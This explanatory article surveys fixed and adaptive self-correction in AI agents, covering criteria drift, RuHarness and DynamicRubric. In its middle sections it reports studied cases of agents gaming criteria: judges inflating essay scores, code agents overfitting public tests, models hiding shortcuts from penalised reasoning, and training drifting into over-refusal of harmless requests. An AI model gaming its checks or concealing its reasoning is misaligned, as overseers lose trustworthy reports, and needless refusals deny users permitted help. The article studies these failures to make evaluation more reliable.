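# Fixed and adaptive self-correction in AI agents: predictability, drift and tuning

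## What fixed and adaptive correction are

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, calling tools and using their results to choose what to do next. The model runs inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that determine what the model reads and what happens to its output. Many agents also check their own work in a correction loop, which much of the literature calls reflection. They produce an output, evaluate it, revise it, and repeat until the output passes or they reach a limit on the number of rounds. Some loops revise only the output, while others revise the agent itself, for instance its prompts or stored instructions, so that the change carries over to later tasks.

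*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that treats reasoning as a control problem, splits the loop into two steps. In round $r$, a critique step reads the task $x$ and the current draft $z_r$ and returns feedback, $c_r = C(x, z_r)$. A refinement step then uses that feedback to produce the next draft, $z_{r+1}$. A wrong assumption can survive several rounds while the draft improves superficially, so the method tends to work best with feedback that is better grounded than the model's own judgment.

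The notation doesn't specify where the critique's criteria come from. A criterion is a rule, test or score that the loop uses to judge an output or a change. In fixed correction the criteria stay the same while the loop runs, whereas in adaptive correction the loop changes its criteria or the way it applies them.

### One agent, two checklists

Suppose an agent writes a weekly sales report for a retailer. Its checklist has three items: every shop's figure matches the sales database, the summary has at most 100 words, and every chart has labelled axes. The first draft fails two items because its summary has 140 words and one chart has unlabelled axes. The agent shortens the summary and labels the axes, and the second draft passes.

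With a fixed checklist, the agent checks the report the same way every week, and anyone with the list can predict whether a draft will pass. Then the retailer opens a shop in Poland, and the agent starts adding złoty to euros. Each shop's figure still matches the database, so the report passes with a meaningless total. Repeating the checks does not help, because none of them covers currencies.

Suppose the agent can now edit the list. After a reader complains about the total, the agent adds a fourth item that requires converting all amounts to euros before adding them, and this fixes the fault. But the agent also finds that the 100-word limit causes most of its failed checks, so it rewrites that item as "the summary is concise". A month later, 250-word summaries pass, though nobody at the retailer decided to allow them. Whether a draft passes in week ten now depends on nine weeks of complaints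 and failures, not just on the original checklist.

The same permission allowed both edits. The currency item brought the checklist closer to the task objective, meaning what the people responsible for the system want from it, and the looser word limit took it further away. The criteria only approximate the objective in both fixed and adaptive loops.

Code can count words and will return the same count every time. Checking the new wording, "concise", requires a judge, which is a language model that scores or compares outputs, often against a rubric (a written list of weighted criteria). A judge may apply the same rubric differently from one call to the next, so fixed criteria do not guarantee identical verdicts.

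### The trade-off as the survey draws it

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) draw the contrast between fixed and adaptive correction in *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent*, a survey of agents that clean data, train models and produce charts. They sort reflection by what drives it, whether it covers one task or many, and how far it adapts.

Structured reflection, the survey's name for fixed correction, uses fixed evaluation criteria. The survey's examples are unit tests, where code must pass predefined cases, and thresholds, where refinement continues until a metric such as accuracy reaches a set value. The process is stable and repeatable, which suits well-defined problems such as hyperparameter tuning, but predefined criteria may miss unexpected edge cases and the qualitative side of open-ended work. Adaptive reflection adjusts its evaluation strategy based on earlier attempts or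 information from other parts of the system. It can therefore improve how it refines, but it requires more computation and, in the survey's words, "careful tuning to prevent unintended biases or instability".

Wang and colleagues assert this trade-off but report no experiment comparing the same agent under fixed and changing criteria, and no estimate of how much predictability an adaptive loop loses. One of their examples also blurs the line between fixed and adaptive correction. In it, a dialogue system shifts towards more context-aware replies when users repeatedly show dissatisfaction. The system changes how it answers, but its standard for a good answer, a satisfied user, may not have changed.

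### What exactly changes

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, sorts such cases using three kinds of component: rules, which constrain what the system does; modification mechanisms, which transform rules; and evaluation criteria, which determine which transformations to keep. In ordinary machine learning, the model's weights are rules, the optimiser is a mechanism and the loss function is a criterion, and changing an output changes none of them.

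Koch then defines four regimes by the deepest component that a change reaches.

| Regime | What the system modifies | The report-writing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing beyond its outputs | Redrafts this week's report |
| Local | A low-level rule | Rewrites its report template |
| Structural | A control rule or a modification mechanism | Rewrites the procedure by which it revises templates |
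| Evaluative | The criterion that selects changes | Rewrites the test that decides which template revisions survive |

In this scheme, the depth of a change is independent of the system's self-knowledge. A system can make a deep change without a description of itself, and it can have a detailed description of itself that doesn't affect what it does.

How to classify the checklist edit depends on how the agent uses the checklist. For Koch, a standard belongs to the evaluative regime only if the selection of other revisions depends on it. A checklist used only to grade reports is therefore a control rule, and editing it is a structural change. If the agent also uses the checklist to decide which new templates to keep, editing it changes the evaluative regime.

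Even then, Koch would hesitate to place the agent in the evaluative regime. The paper's table of regimes lists "No uncontroversial current example" of an artificial system there, because designers or a fixed higher criterion generally govern the change. The report-writing agent edits its list under a standing instruction to reduce complaints, which it never edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own improvement code, is a structural case on Koch's reading, since its selection criteria come from outside. Koch also argues that any definite decision to keep a change needs some context that stays stable while the decision is made. This leads to what Koch calls the evaluative lock, the problem that a change to the judging criterion must itself be judged by something. An adaptive loop can therefore adapt only from one decision to the next.

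### Where the system ends

Whether a change counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When an external optimiser adjusts a model's weights, the model is modified but does not modify itself. If one treats the model and optimiser as a single system, the same change can count as self-modification. Koch adds that widening the boundary in this way changes the object of study and does not support any stronger claim about the model alone.

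The sales agent is ambiguous in the same way, because whether it modifies itself depends on what counts as the agent. The model's weights never change, and the checklist is a file in the harness. The model and harness together form a system that modifies itself when it edits the checklist, but the model alone only outputs text. If a separate model edits the checklist, the system modifies itself only if it includes that model too.

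Other papers use different definitions. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require only that the learning loop run without continuous human supervision once deployed. Outside teachers, verifiers, critics and reward models may take part. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that covers robots, requires the change to act on the agent's model, harness or body (the only exception is the virtual environment in which it practises), and the agent must keep and reuse each change over repeated cycles. A stricter version of this definition adds an acceptance metric, under which the agent keeps a change only if its success rate on later tasks, not used to form the change, is at least as high as the old version's.

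The same software can be fixed under one of these definitions and adaptive under another. A claim that a system "changed its own criteria" may mean only that a model rewrote a file its developers had marked as editable, so the claim is hard to assess unless the boundary is specified.

### Diagnostic and acceptance criteria

Criteria do two jobs in a correction loop. A diagnostic criterion finds faults and suggests changes. An acceptance criterion decides whether a change stays. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, build this separation into their formal description of self-improving agents. One round takes the current system $A_t$, generates a candidate with a function $P$, attaches feedback to it with $F$, and passes both to a retention function $R$, which determines the next system:

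$$A_{t+1} = R(A_t, F(P(A_t)))$$

The acceptance criterion is a setting of $R$. It may require only that a modified file compiles, or it may use the result on one task, an aggregate benchmark score, or a mixture of performance, cost and stability. Diagnostic information reaches $P$ by other routes, such as execution records and written critiques. GEPA, a method that evolves prompts, uses scores to compare candidates and detailed execution feedback to write revisions. Some systems accept changes without a performance test. Zhou and colleagues include ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice for an agent, and A-MEM, which organizes an agent's memory, among these systems because both add new entries directly.

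Many systems that their developers call adaptive change only the diagnostic side. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), for example, rubric criteria are added and retired as the agent's weaknesses shift, and these criteria guide changes to the harness. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support agent for supercomputer users in which the diagnostic rules and even the judge's instructions may change. Each change must first be validated against an anchor, a reference the loop cannot alter, which here is a frozen set of expert judgements from separate sessions. Human reviewers have the final say over anything that reaches users.

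If only the diagnostic criteria change, the agent's proposed changes become harder to predict, but the test each proposal must pass is still known. If the acceptance criteria change too, the test also becomes uncertain. The sales checklist is used both to find faults and to clear reports for sending, so editing it makes both the proposals and the test harder to predict.

A frozen acceptance test can reject a change that makes a later repair possible. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which an agent's paper searches keep failing and its logs do not show why. The agent edits its logging code to record the request parameters, and the new logs reveal a date format that the search tool rejects. The agent can then repair the dates in the next round. But the logging edit fixed nothing by itself, so a rule that keeps only changes that raise the score would have discarded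 it and prevented the repair.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, points out that an evaluation set used repeatedly can become part of the search feedback even when the evaluator's source code never changes. The agent's proposals come to fit those particular cases. A held-out set guards against this only while its test cases are kept away from whatever proposes and selects changes. Lu also asks developers to record a change of evaluator separately from a change of agent, because otherwise a rise in the score could come from either.

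### Predictability, drift, bias and instability

Predictability is how well one can forecast a system's later outputs and acceptance decisions from its starting state. Some recent systems make it possible to measure one form of predictability for each edit. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), each edit to a coding agent's harness comes with a list of the failures it should fix and the regressions it might cause, and the system undoes the edit if the fixes do not appear. In a worked example from *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), only one of the five fixes the agent had forecast appeared, yet the score on that group of tasks rose from 10.0 to 62.5. The paper calls this the typical case. A forecast can therefore be right about direction and wrong about most details, so a claim of predictability should specify its level of detail. Change does not always make a system harder to forecast.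 Zhao (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, reports that an agent's forecasts of its own modifications grew more accurate as its forecasting model evolved.

Drift is a cumulative, unchosen change in criteria or behaviour away from a stated reference. Either can drift without the other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 blind votes on pairs of language models whose versions never changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%, so the voters' standard had changed. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that the opposite can also happen. An agent can pass the same timed test with a higher score at every step while its true score falls, because it gains tasks within the time limit but loses a larger number that it used to solve after the limit,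 which the test does not measure. Fixed criteria therefore do not prevent drift in behaviour.

Drift here means change that nobody chose. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) uses the term "criteria drift" more broadly. In that study, nine people graded a language model's outputs, and five of them wanted to add criteria or reinterpreted old ones as they saw more examples. Some of those changes were considered decisions, so they aren't drift in the narrower sense.

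Bias is a consistent error in one direction, relative to the task objective. A judge that always favours longer reports is biased from its first verdict, but predictably so. Bias becomes drift when a loop reuses its own results as input. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026), models repeatedly rewrote expert instructions with no task, test or judgement to guide them. The text moved towards what each model would have written unaided, losing first the expert knowledge that the model would not have supplied. After thirty rounds, agents using the rewritten instructions scored 15 points lower on average on SkillsBench, a benchmark for such instructions. The experiment lacks the evaluation step of a full correction loop, but it isolates how a model's own habits affect anything it revises repeatedly.

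A correction loop is unstable if its errors grow or oscillate from round to round instead of dying out. *CyberCorrect* (2026), a self-correction method modelled on control engineering, tests for both. It treats the loop as oscillating if the current answer equals the one from two rounds ago but differs from the one in between, and then picks the version with the lowest error score. It treats the loop as overshooting if the estimated severity of the error rises by more than 0.1 after a correction, and then restores the previous version. Neither test checks whether the loop's criteria have changed, so an adaptive loop can drift for months without triggering either. A loop with a fixed checklist can also be unstable without drifting, by alternating indefinitely between two wrong answers.

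## Correction against fixed criteria

Before running a loop with fixed criteria, one can try to forecast when it will stop, how much it will cost to run and what a pass will mean. How well this works depends on whether code, a numerical metric or a language model applies the criteria.

### Unit tests with retries

The agent writes a program, runs the unit tests, reads the error messages, edits the program and runs the tests again. It stops when every test passes or when it has used up its allowed attempts.

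If every attempt passes with the same probability $p$, regardless of earlier attempts, a loop with at most $k$ attempts ends in a pass with probability $1-(1-p)^k$ and uses $(1-(1-p)^k)/p$ attempts on average. Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent learns from the error messages, so these formulas give only a first estimate.

A program that passes its tests may still be wrong on inputs that weren't tested, and retries let more such programs through. Suppose a single attempt produces a correct program 30% of the time and a faulty program that passes anyway 5% of the time. Allowing up to five attempts raises the chance of ending up with a correct program to 76%, but it also raises the chance of accepting a faulty one to 13%. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, one misreading of the task can affect both, and the chance of accepting a faulty program may be much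 higher.

### Revision until a metric passes a threshold

An agent that builds a prediction model might adjust the model's settings until its accuracy on a set of validation cases reaches 83%. The stopping rule is exact, but nobody knows in advance whether the model will reach the threshold. Without a limit on the number of rounds, the loop could run indefinitely.

The measured accuracy is also only an estimate. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% and none of the agent's changes improves it. With 400 validation cases, a single measurement still reaches 83% about 7% of the time. If twenty versions make unrelated errors, at least one reaches 83% about three times in four. Versions of the same model usually share many errors, which lowers this figure, but a loop that stops at the first version that passes still tends to stop on a measurement that is too high by chance. The score on a fresh held-out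 set is a fairer estimate of what the loop achieved.

### Self-critique under a constant prompt

Two well-known methods from 2023 rely on the model's own judgment. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al.), the model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it based on the criticism. Three rounds take seven calls to the model. In Reflexion (Shinn et al.), the model answers and then judges whether its answer is correct. If it decides the answer is wrong, it writes a short reflection on what may have gone wrong and tries again with that reflection in its prompt.

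With a set number of rounds, Self-Refine uses a fairly predictable amount of compute, but it returns the last draft regardless of quality, so there is no pass to interpret. Reflexion does check whether an answer passes, but a pass means only that the model rated its own answer correct. The compute Reflexion uses depends on how often that happens.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested both methods, along with others, on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. Critiques and rewrites make a model generate more text, and more text tends to raise accuracy by itself. Mirzaei therefore counted every token (the word fragments that models write) and compared each method with repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens. Repeated sampling means asking the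 same question several times and keeping the most frequent answer.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt: accuracy (tokens) | Self-Refine: accuracy (tokens) | Repeated sampling at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% (292) | 72.0% (1,784) | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% (566) | 47.3% (3,467) | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% (295) | 83.3% (1,436) | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% (550) | 58.7% (2,705) | 63.7% |
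| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% (291) | 88.7% (1,374) | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% (543) | 66.7% (2,627) | 73.0% |

Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single attempt in five of the six settings, while using roughly five to six times as many tokens, and scored lower in the sixth. Mirzaei made 36 comparisons of the methods against repeated sampling, and no method was reliably better in any of them. In ten comparisons, the method was reliably worse after a correction for multiple tests within each setting, and two of those ten results remained significant under a stricter correction across all 36.

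The smallest model's self-check passed all 300 of its answers, so Reflexion never triggered a reflection. However, 39 of the 150 GSM8K answers and 81 of the 150 MATH-500 answers were wrong. The loop was perfectly predictable, but a pass did not indicate whether an answer was right. Its GSM8K score of 74.0% for only 323 tokens per question looked efficient because the loop amounted to a single attempt and a short self-check. When Mirzaei forced the model to reflect and retry three times, it scored 43.3% on MATH-500, 9.0 points below repeated sampling with the same compute.

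Under the same prompt, the 3B model stopped immediately on 77% of the GSM8K questions but on only 31% of the MATH-500 questions. It used an average of 712 tokens on GSM8K and 2,592 on MATH-500. Keeping the prompt constant therefore doesn't keep token use constant, and anyone who evaluates such a loop should report how often it runs.

To isolate the effect of judging, Mirzaei also had each model generate eight answers and pick the best, then compared its pick with the most frequent of the eight. The most frequent answer was more accurate by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models, but by only 1 to 2 points at 7B, where the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model picked the most frequent answer more often. When the two answers differed and exactly one was right, the model's pick was right at most a third of the time.

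These results apply to small models and to questions with one checkable answer. Models in current agents are far more capable, and Mirzaei did not test whether self-critique is worthwhile for them. Repeated sampling also needs answers that can be counted, so it isn't an alternative for a sales report or an essay, where critique may help more.

### What nobody wrote down

A fixed loop misses any fault that its criteria don't cover, as the sales agent did with its mixed currencies. Optimising for the written criteria can also make unwritten qualities worse. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues consider an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter and can read its earlier tweets. As the agent revised its tweets for engagement, their toxicity increased as well, because the objective didn't mention toxicity and nothing else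 in the loop limited it.

A longer list can cover more faults, but it takes more judge calls. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that scoring each criterion separately takes one call per criterion, so a list of twenty items needs twenty calls for every output. Broad criteria such as "helpful" cover more ground with fewer items, but leave more to the judge's interpretation. Shan and Shao put the rank correlation between judges and people on such qualities at only 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement, even when each performance level is described. A longer list also still contains only the faults that somebody thought of before the loop started.

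### When every output passes

A criterion is most useful for comparing outputs when some pass and others fail. If a share $p$ of outputs passes, the chance that the criterion separates two randomly chosen outputs is $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% when half pass, about 10% when 95% pass, and zero when all pass. Once all outputs pass every criterion, the loop has no basis for preferring one draft over another, even if a reader would see a clear difference.

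The same thing happens in training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, rewards each output relative to the others in its group. If every output in the group gets the same mark, the model gets no signal about which to imitate.

A pass rate of 100% can mean that the outputs are good or that the judge accepts everything, as the smallest model did in Mirzaei's experiment. Shan and Shao suggest measuring a rubric's discriminative power directly, by checking how often it picks the better of two responses on held-out preference data.

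A criterion that every output passes may still be worth keeping as an acceptance criterion. For example, a unit test that has passed for a year will still catch an edit that breaks the behavior it tests. But such a criterion no longer helps the agent find improvements, so some adaptive systems remove such criteria from their diagnostic rubrics and write harder ones.

### Gaming a fixed criterion

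Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Repeated selection or revision against an imperfect criterion is enough to cause it, even without any intent to cheat.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed this with a fixed rubric in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One instance of a language model judged each essay, scoring it from 1 to 10 overall and on grammar, depth, detail and style. Another instance of the same model then revised the essay using the judge's feedback. The loop ran for five rounds. Three human annotators then graded each version on the same rubric, and no annotator saw more than one version of the same essay.

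With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Over the following rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both kept rising. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but less, and the human scores eventually rose too.

The experiment included a second judge, identical to the first except that it saw one essay at a time without the earlier conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the conversation history seems to matter. When the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge exploit the same misreadings of the rubric because they are the same model, but that can't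 be the whole explanation, since the second judge was the same model too. Giving the judge a fresh context is a simple precaution, although the evidence for it comes from one task and models that are now old.

Later work found related problems. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, could game a task's specification after repeated reflection, without additional training. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) examined thousands of runs in which agents based on three frontier models optimised code against public tests without seeing a second set of more realistic tasks. On KernelBench, a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the public score without any gain on the hidden tasks. On ALE-Bench, which covers algorithmic problems, 46.8% did.

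The exploitation rate rose with longer runs, from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. Adding a self-critique step lowered the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points in some cases, but had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and sometimes increased the rate. These figures probably overstate deliberate exploitation, because the definition also counts ordinary overfitting, where the code happens to suit the public tests. The result is the same for someone who relies on the score. The scores came from running the code, which indicates that the problem isn't specific to language-model judges.

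When the criterion is written in words, an agent that games it often does so through what it writes. Shan and Shao describe responses padded to look complete, refusals of harmless requests to score well on safety, and responses that merely repeat the rubric's terms, for example by stating that the model has checked for safety.

Google found a related effect in training when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the course of training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. But solution features that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without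 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This was a small run that did not feed into any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the mentions, but it doesn't establish that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts. The danger for correction loops is using the same text for both diagnosis and acceptance. An agent's reasoning can help locate faults, but it becomes a less reliable guide to what the agent did once a loop rewards or penalises its contents.

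### The same words, a different measurement

Even without gaming, a criterion can come to measure something else while its wording stays the same. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift and identify three causes: the outputs change, the model learns to satisfy the wording but not its purpose, or the evaluator changes.

Even when the prompt and the judge stay the same, a "fail" verdict can become less reliable as the agent improves. Suppose a judge always passes 95% of correct reports and 20% of faulty ones. When half of all reports are correct, 94% of those that fail are faulty. When the agent has improved and 95% are correct, only 46% of those that fail are faulty. A loop that revises every failed report would then make more than half its revisions to reports that needed none, and each of those revisions could introduce an error.

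For the second cause, Shan and Shao cite Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback guided by written principles. When training pushed too hard on harmlessness, the model shifted from avoiding harm towards refusing anything potentially sensitive, although the principle's wording stayed the same. This is also gaming, because after enough optimisation a high harmlessness score indicates caution more than the absence of harm.

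The third cause arises when developers train the judge alongside the model it scores. The criterion may still read "mathematical accuracy", but an updated judge can score the same answer differently. Only this cause changes the scores of old outputs, so rescoring a frozen set of answers can reveal it but not the other two.

The evidence for semantic drift is weaker than the evidence for reward hacking. Shan and Shao present it as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding. They cite as direct evidence EvoLM, a system whose rubrics developed from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" into specific checks, such as whether the answer is 144. But the rubrics' wording changed, so the example doesn't show drift under fixed wording. The Constitutional AI case fits the claim better.

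A judge's verdicts can also shift without any training. In the essay experiment, the model and rubric stayed the same, but access to the conversation history alone moved the scores away from human judgment. The order of the candidates can matter too. When Mirzaei asked the smallest model to choose the best of eight solutions, it picked the first one about three-quarters of the time. And if a provider replaces the model behind a judge between two batches of tests, the scores may change even if the rubric stays the same.

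## How systems revise their own evaluation criteria

Several systems from 2026 rewrite their rubrics as the agent or model improves, so that the criteria don't end up passing everything. New criteria are easy to generate, but it is harder to ensure that they still measure what people want. The systems below handle this in quite different ways.

### RuHarness

*When the Critic Falls Behind* describes RuHarness, a system from October 2026 that improves an agent by editing its harness without changing the language model's weights. In each round, the agent first attempts a set of practice tasks. The same model then writes reports on the failures, turns them into criteria, judges the runs and plans edits to the harness.

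A failure report records the step where progress stopped, quotes the command or error message from that step word for word, and gives a specific action the agent could have taken instead. The prompt rules out remarks such as "should have been more careful". The model then reads many of these reports, along with reports on successful runs and a list of the failures that no existing criterion caught, and proposes new criteria.

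Each criterion must describe something the agent visibly does. "The agent adapts its strategy when previous actions fail" is too vague. An acceptable version requires the agent's next action to target a different mechanism once the same action has failed twice with the same error. Criteria must also require behavior rather than prohibit it, because an agent that did nothing could satisfy a prohibition.

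A judge then reads the runs and marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. The judge does not see whether a run succeeded, so it cannot lower a run's marks just because it failed.

RuHarness rejects a new criterion if it is inapplicable in more than 80% of assessments, if no failed run violates it, or if more than 90% of all runs and more than 90% of successful runs violate it. The remaining criteria move between four states.

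| State | Role | How a criterion leaves this state |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | Not yet in use | Becomes active once violations predict failure at all; retires if no run violates it for four rounds |
| Active | Can guide edits | Becomes dormant if its violation rate stays below 5%, or it keeps applying less often, for three rounds; retires if violations barely predict failure for three rounds |
| Dormant | Monitored only | Becomes active again if its violation rate reaches 15%; retires after four dormant rounds |
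| Retired | None | Never |

If a later edit brings back an old fault, the dormant criterion for it can return to use without the model having to rediscover it. After four dormant rounds, however, the system would need to write a new one.

### How RuHarness ranks its criteria

RuHarness gives each active criterion a utility, which it recalculates every round:

$$U = D + 0.5\,C + P + 0.5\,N - 0.5\,\mathrm{Red}$$

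- $D$, discrimination, is the violation rate among failed runs minus the rate among successful runs, counting only runs where the criterion applies.
- $C$, coverage, is the share of all failed runs that violate the criterion.
- $P$, predictive validity, is the failure rate among runs that violate the criterion minus the failure rate among all runs where it applies.
- $N$, novelty, is the share of failed runs that violate this criterion and no other.
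- $\mathrm{Red}$, redundancy, is the greatest overlap between the runs that violate this criterion and the runs that violate any other.

Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail, and one criterion requires the agent to open its output file before finishing. The criterion applies to 30 failed runs, of which 20 violate it, and to 50 successful runs, of which 10 violate it. Then $D = 20/30 - 10/50 = 0.47$, $C = 20/40 = 0.50$ and $P = 20/30 - 30/80 = 0.29$. If $N$ is 0.10 and $\mathrm{Red}$ is 0.40, the utility is 0.86.

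Now suppose an edit to the harness mostly fixes this fault. Of the next 100 runs, 30 fail. The criterion applies to 20 of the failed runs and 60 of the successful ones, and just one run in each group violates it. With $N$ at zero and $\mathrm{Red}$ at 0.20, the utility drops to 0.20. The criterion is worded the same but now has much less influence on the next edit.

Most of that remaining utility comes from $P$, which is still 0.25 but is based on only two violations. To avoid relying on so little evidence, RuHarness ranks criteria by a cautious estimate of utility. It draws 2,000 plausible sets of underlying rates, given the observed counts, and uses the 20th percentile of the resulting utilities.

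RuHarness puts the ten highest-ranked criteria into a prompt for up to three candidate edits, each changing at most three components of the harness. It checks that each edit fits the evidence, then runs the candidates and the current harness on separate validation tasks. It keeps the best candidate only if that candidate's average score exceeds the current harness's by more than 0.05.

The task objective, the benchmark's scoring and this validation gate stay fixed, so only the diagnostic criteria adapt. If the sales agent worked this way, it could drop the word limit from its own rubric, but a 250-word summary would still fail the retailer's test.

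The fixed scoring also constrains the rubric. The judge has no information about which runs succeeded, but the utility formula uses that information. Even a sensible-sounding criterion is dropped from the rubric when its violations no longer correlate with failure.

### What changing the criteria gained

The evaluation compared RuHarness with five other methods for improving agents, using two language models. The tasks came from EvoAgentBench, a benchmark that covers information retrieval, office-style knowledge work, software engineering, coding problems and mathematics. Held-in scores come from the practice tasks, and held-out scores from unseen test tasks.

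| Version | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, held-in | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, held-out | GLM-4.7-Flash, held-in | GLM-4.7-Flash, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 54.6 | 44.2 | 33.6 | 24.5 |
| Best other method | 60.7 | 49.2 | 40.6 | 32.7 |
| RuHarness | 62.4 | 53.7 | 43.3 | 38.0 |

RuHarness led by 1.7 and 2.7 points on the practice tasks and by 4.5 and 5.3 points on the unseen ones. If it had mainly learned the quirks of the practice tasks, its lead would likely have been smaller on the unseen ones.

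Each domain has only 36 to 100 test tasks. In software engineering with the Qwen model, RuHarness solved 23 tasks and the next-best method solved 21. RuHarness kept its lead over three repeated runs in each of two settings, averaging 50.0 against 47.3 on knowledge work with Qwen and 51.9 against 45.4 on software engineering with GLM. The standard deviations were between 1.6 and 3.2 points, so the lead on knowledge work is weak evidence and the lead with GLM is stronger.

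The data science survey lacks a comparison of the same agent with fixed and with changing criteria. An ablation, which removes or freezes one component at a time, comes closer to providing one. It used the Qwen model.

| Version | Held-in | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Full RuHarness | 62.4 | 53.7 |
| All ranked criteria instead of the top ten | 59.1 | 49.0 |
| No rubric | 57.1 | 45.8 |
| Initial rubric, frozen | 56.5 | 44.4 |

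*When the Critic Falls Behind* concludes that a frozen rubric can become counterproductive as the harness changes. In its tests, the agent did slightly worse with a frozen rubric than with no rubric, and barely better on unseen tasks than the unmodified agent.

The results by domain are more mixed. On held-out tasks, the frozen rubric beat having no rubric in information retrieval, software engineering and mathematics. It lost by 10 points in knowledge work and by 8 on coding problems, which was enough to pull the average down. A stale rubric can do harm, but this experiment doesn't show that it usually does.

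The coding result also shows that a loop with a fixed acceptance gate can finish below its starting point. The frozen-rubric version scored 57.0 on held-out coding problems, compared with 65.1 for the unmodified agent, and 76.6 on the practice problems, compared with 83.6. Yet every edit it kept had beaten the previous harness on the 54 validation problems.

Other measurements support the explanation that the agent's weaknesses changed and the frozen rubric no longer matched them. In knowledge work, the frozen rubric's top criteria covered a shrinking share of the failures over successive rounds, while the evolving rubric's coverage stayed high in most rounds. When a criterion entered the top ten, its violation rate hardly changed in the next round but fell in later ones. The drop was clearer where the system had accepted an edit to the harness.

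In one run, the early rubric required the agent to execute the scripts it wrote. Two rounds later, the rubric required it to examine the cause of an error. Later criteria required the agent to confirm that the output file existed, and then to check the filename with code. By round eight, the agent had to check that reference files existed before reading them. Each addition sensibly refines the previous one, but the whole sequence would have been hard to predict from the first rubric.

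### DynamicRubric and why score gaps matter

RuHarness uses its criteria to find faults and a separate test to decide what to keep. In DynamicRubric, a training method from July 2026, the changing criteria supply the reward. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) starts with two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One copy is the policy, the model that the developers want to improve, and the other writes rubrics. A third model, with frozen weights, acts as the judge.

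For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses. The rubric writer reads the prompt and all eight responses, then writes yes-or-no criteria for that set and weights each one from 1 to 5. The judge applies every criterion to every response. A response's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Training alternates between the two models. The rubric writer first adapts to the current policy's responses, and the policy then trains on the resulting scores.

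Why should the rubric writer care about differences between responses rather than about how high they score? Take one prompt and $K$ responses. Let $E_i$ be the score of response $i$, and let $\alpha_i$ be its share of the probability that the policy assigns to these $K$ responses. The policy's expected score within the set is

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i E_i.$$

The shares must add up to one, so training can make one response more likely only by making others less likely. If it moves a small amount $\varepsilon$ from response $j$ to response $i$, the expected score changes by

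$$\big[(\alpha_i+\varepsilon)E_i+(\alpha_j-\varepsilon)E_j\big]-\big[\alpha_iE_i+\alpha_jE_j\big]=\varepsilon\,(E_i-E_j).$$

Moving probability from a lower-scoring option to a higher-scoring one raises the expected score by the gap between the two scores, per unit of probability moved. Any other small change to the probabilities is a combination of such transfers, so the gaps determine which way training pushes the policy. Adding 0.2 to every score would not change that direction, because the gaps would stay the same.

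For example, if two responses score 0.9 and 0.6, moving one percentage point of probability from the second to the first raises the expected score by 0.003. If both score 0.9, the expected score doesn't change. The same derivation applies when the judge is wrong, so if it gives the worse response the higher score, training shifts probability toward that response just as strongly.

### The reversed-verdict problem

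The policy's new responses have no quality labels. The rubric writer can still learn from them through a discriminability reward, which is highest when criteria split the responses evenly:

$$R_{\text{disc}}=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$, and $\bar v_m$ is the share of responses that meet it. The term $\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)$ is half the chance, given in the previous section, that criterion $m$ separates two randomly chosen responses.

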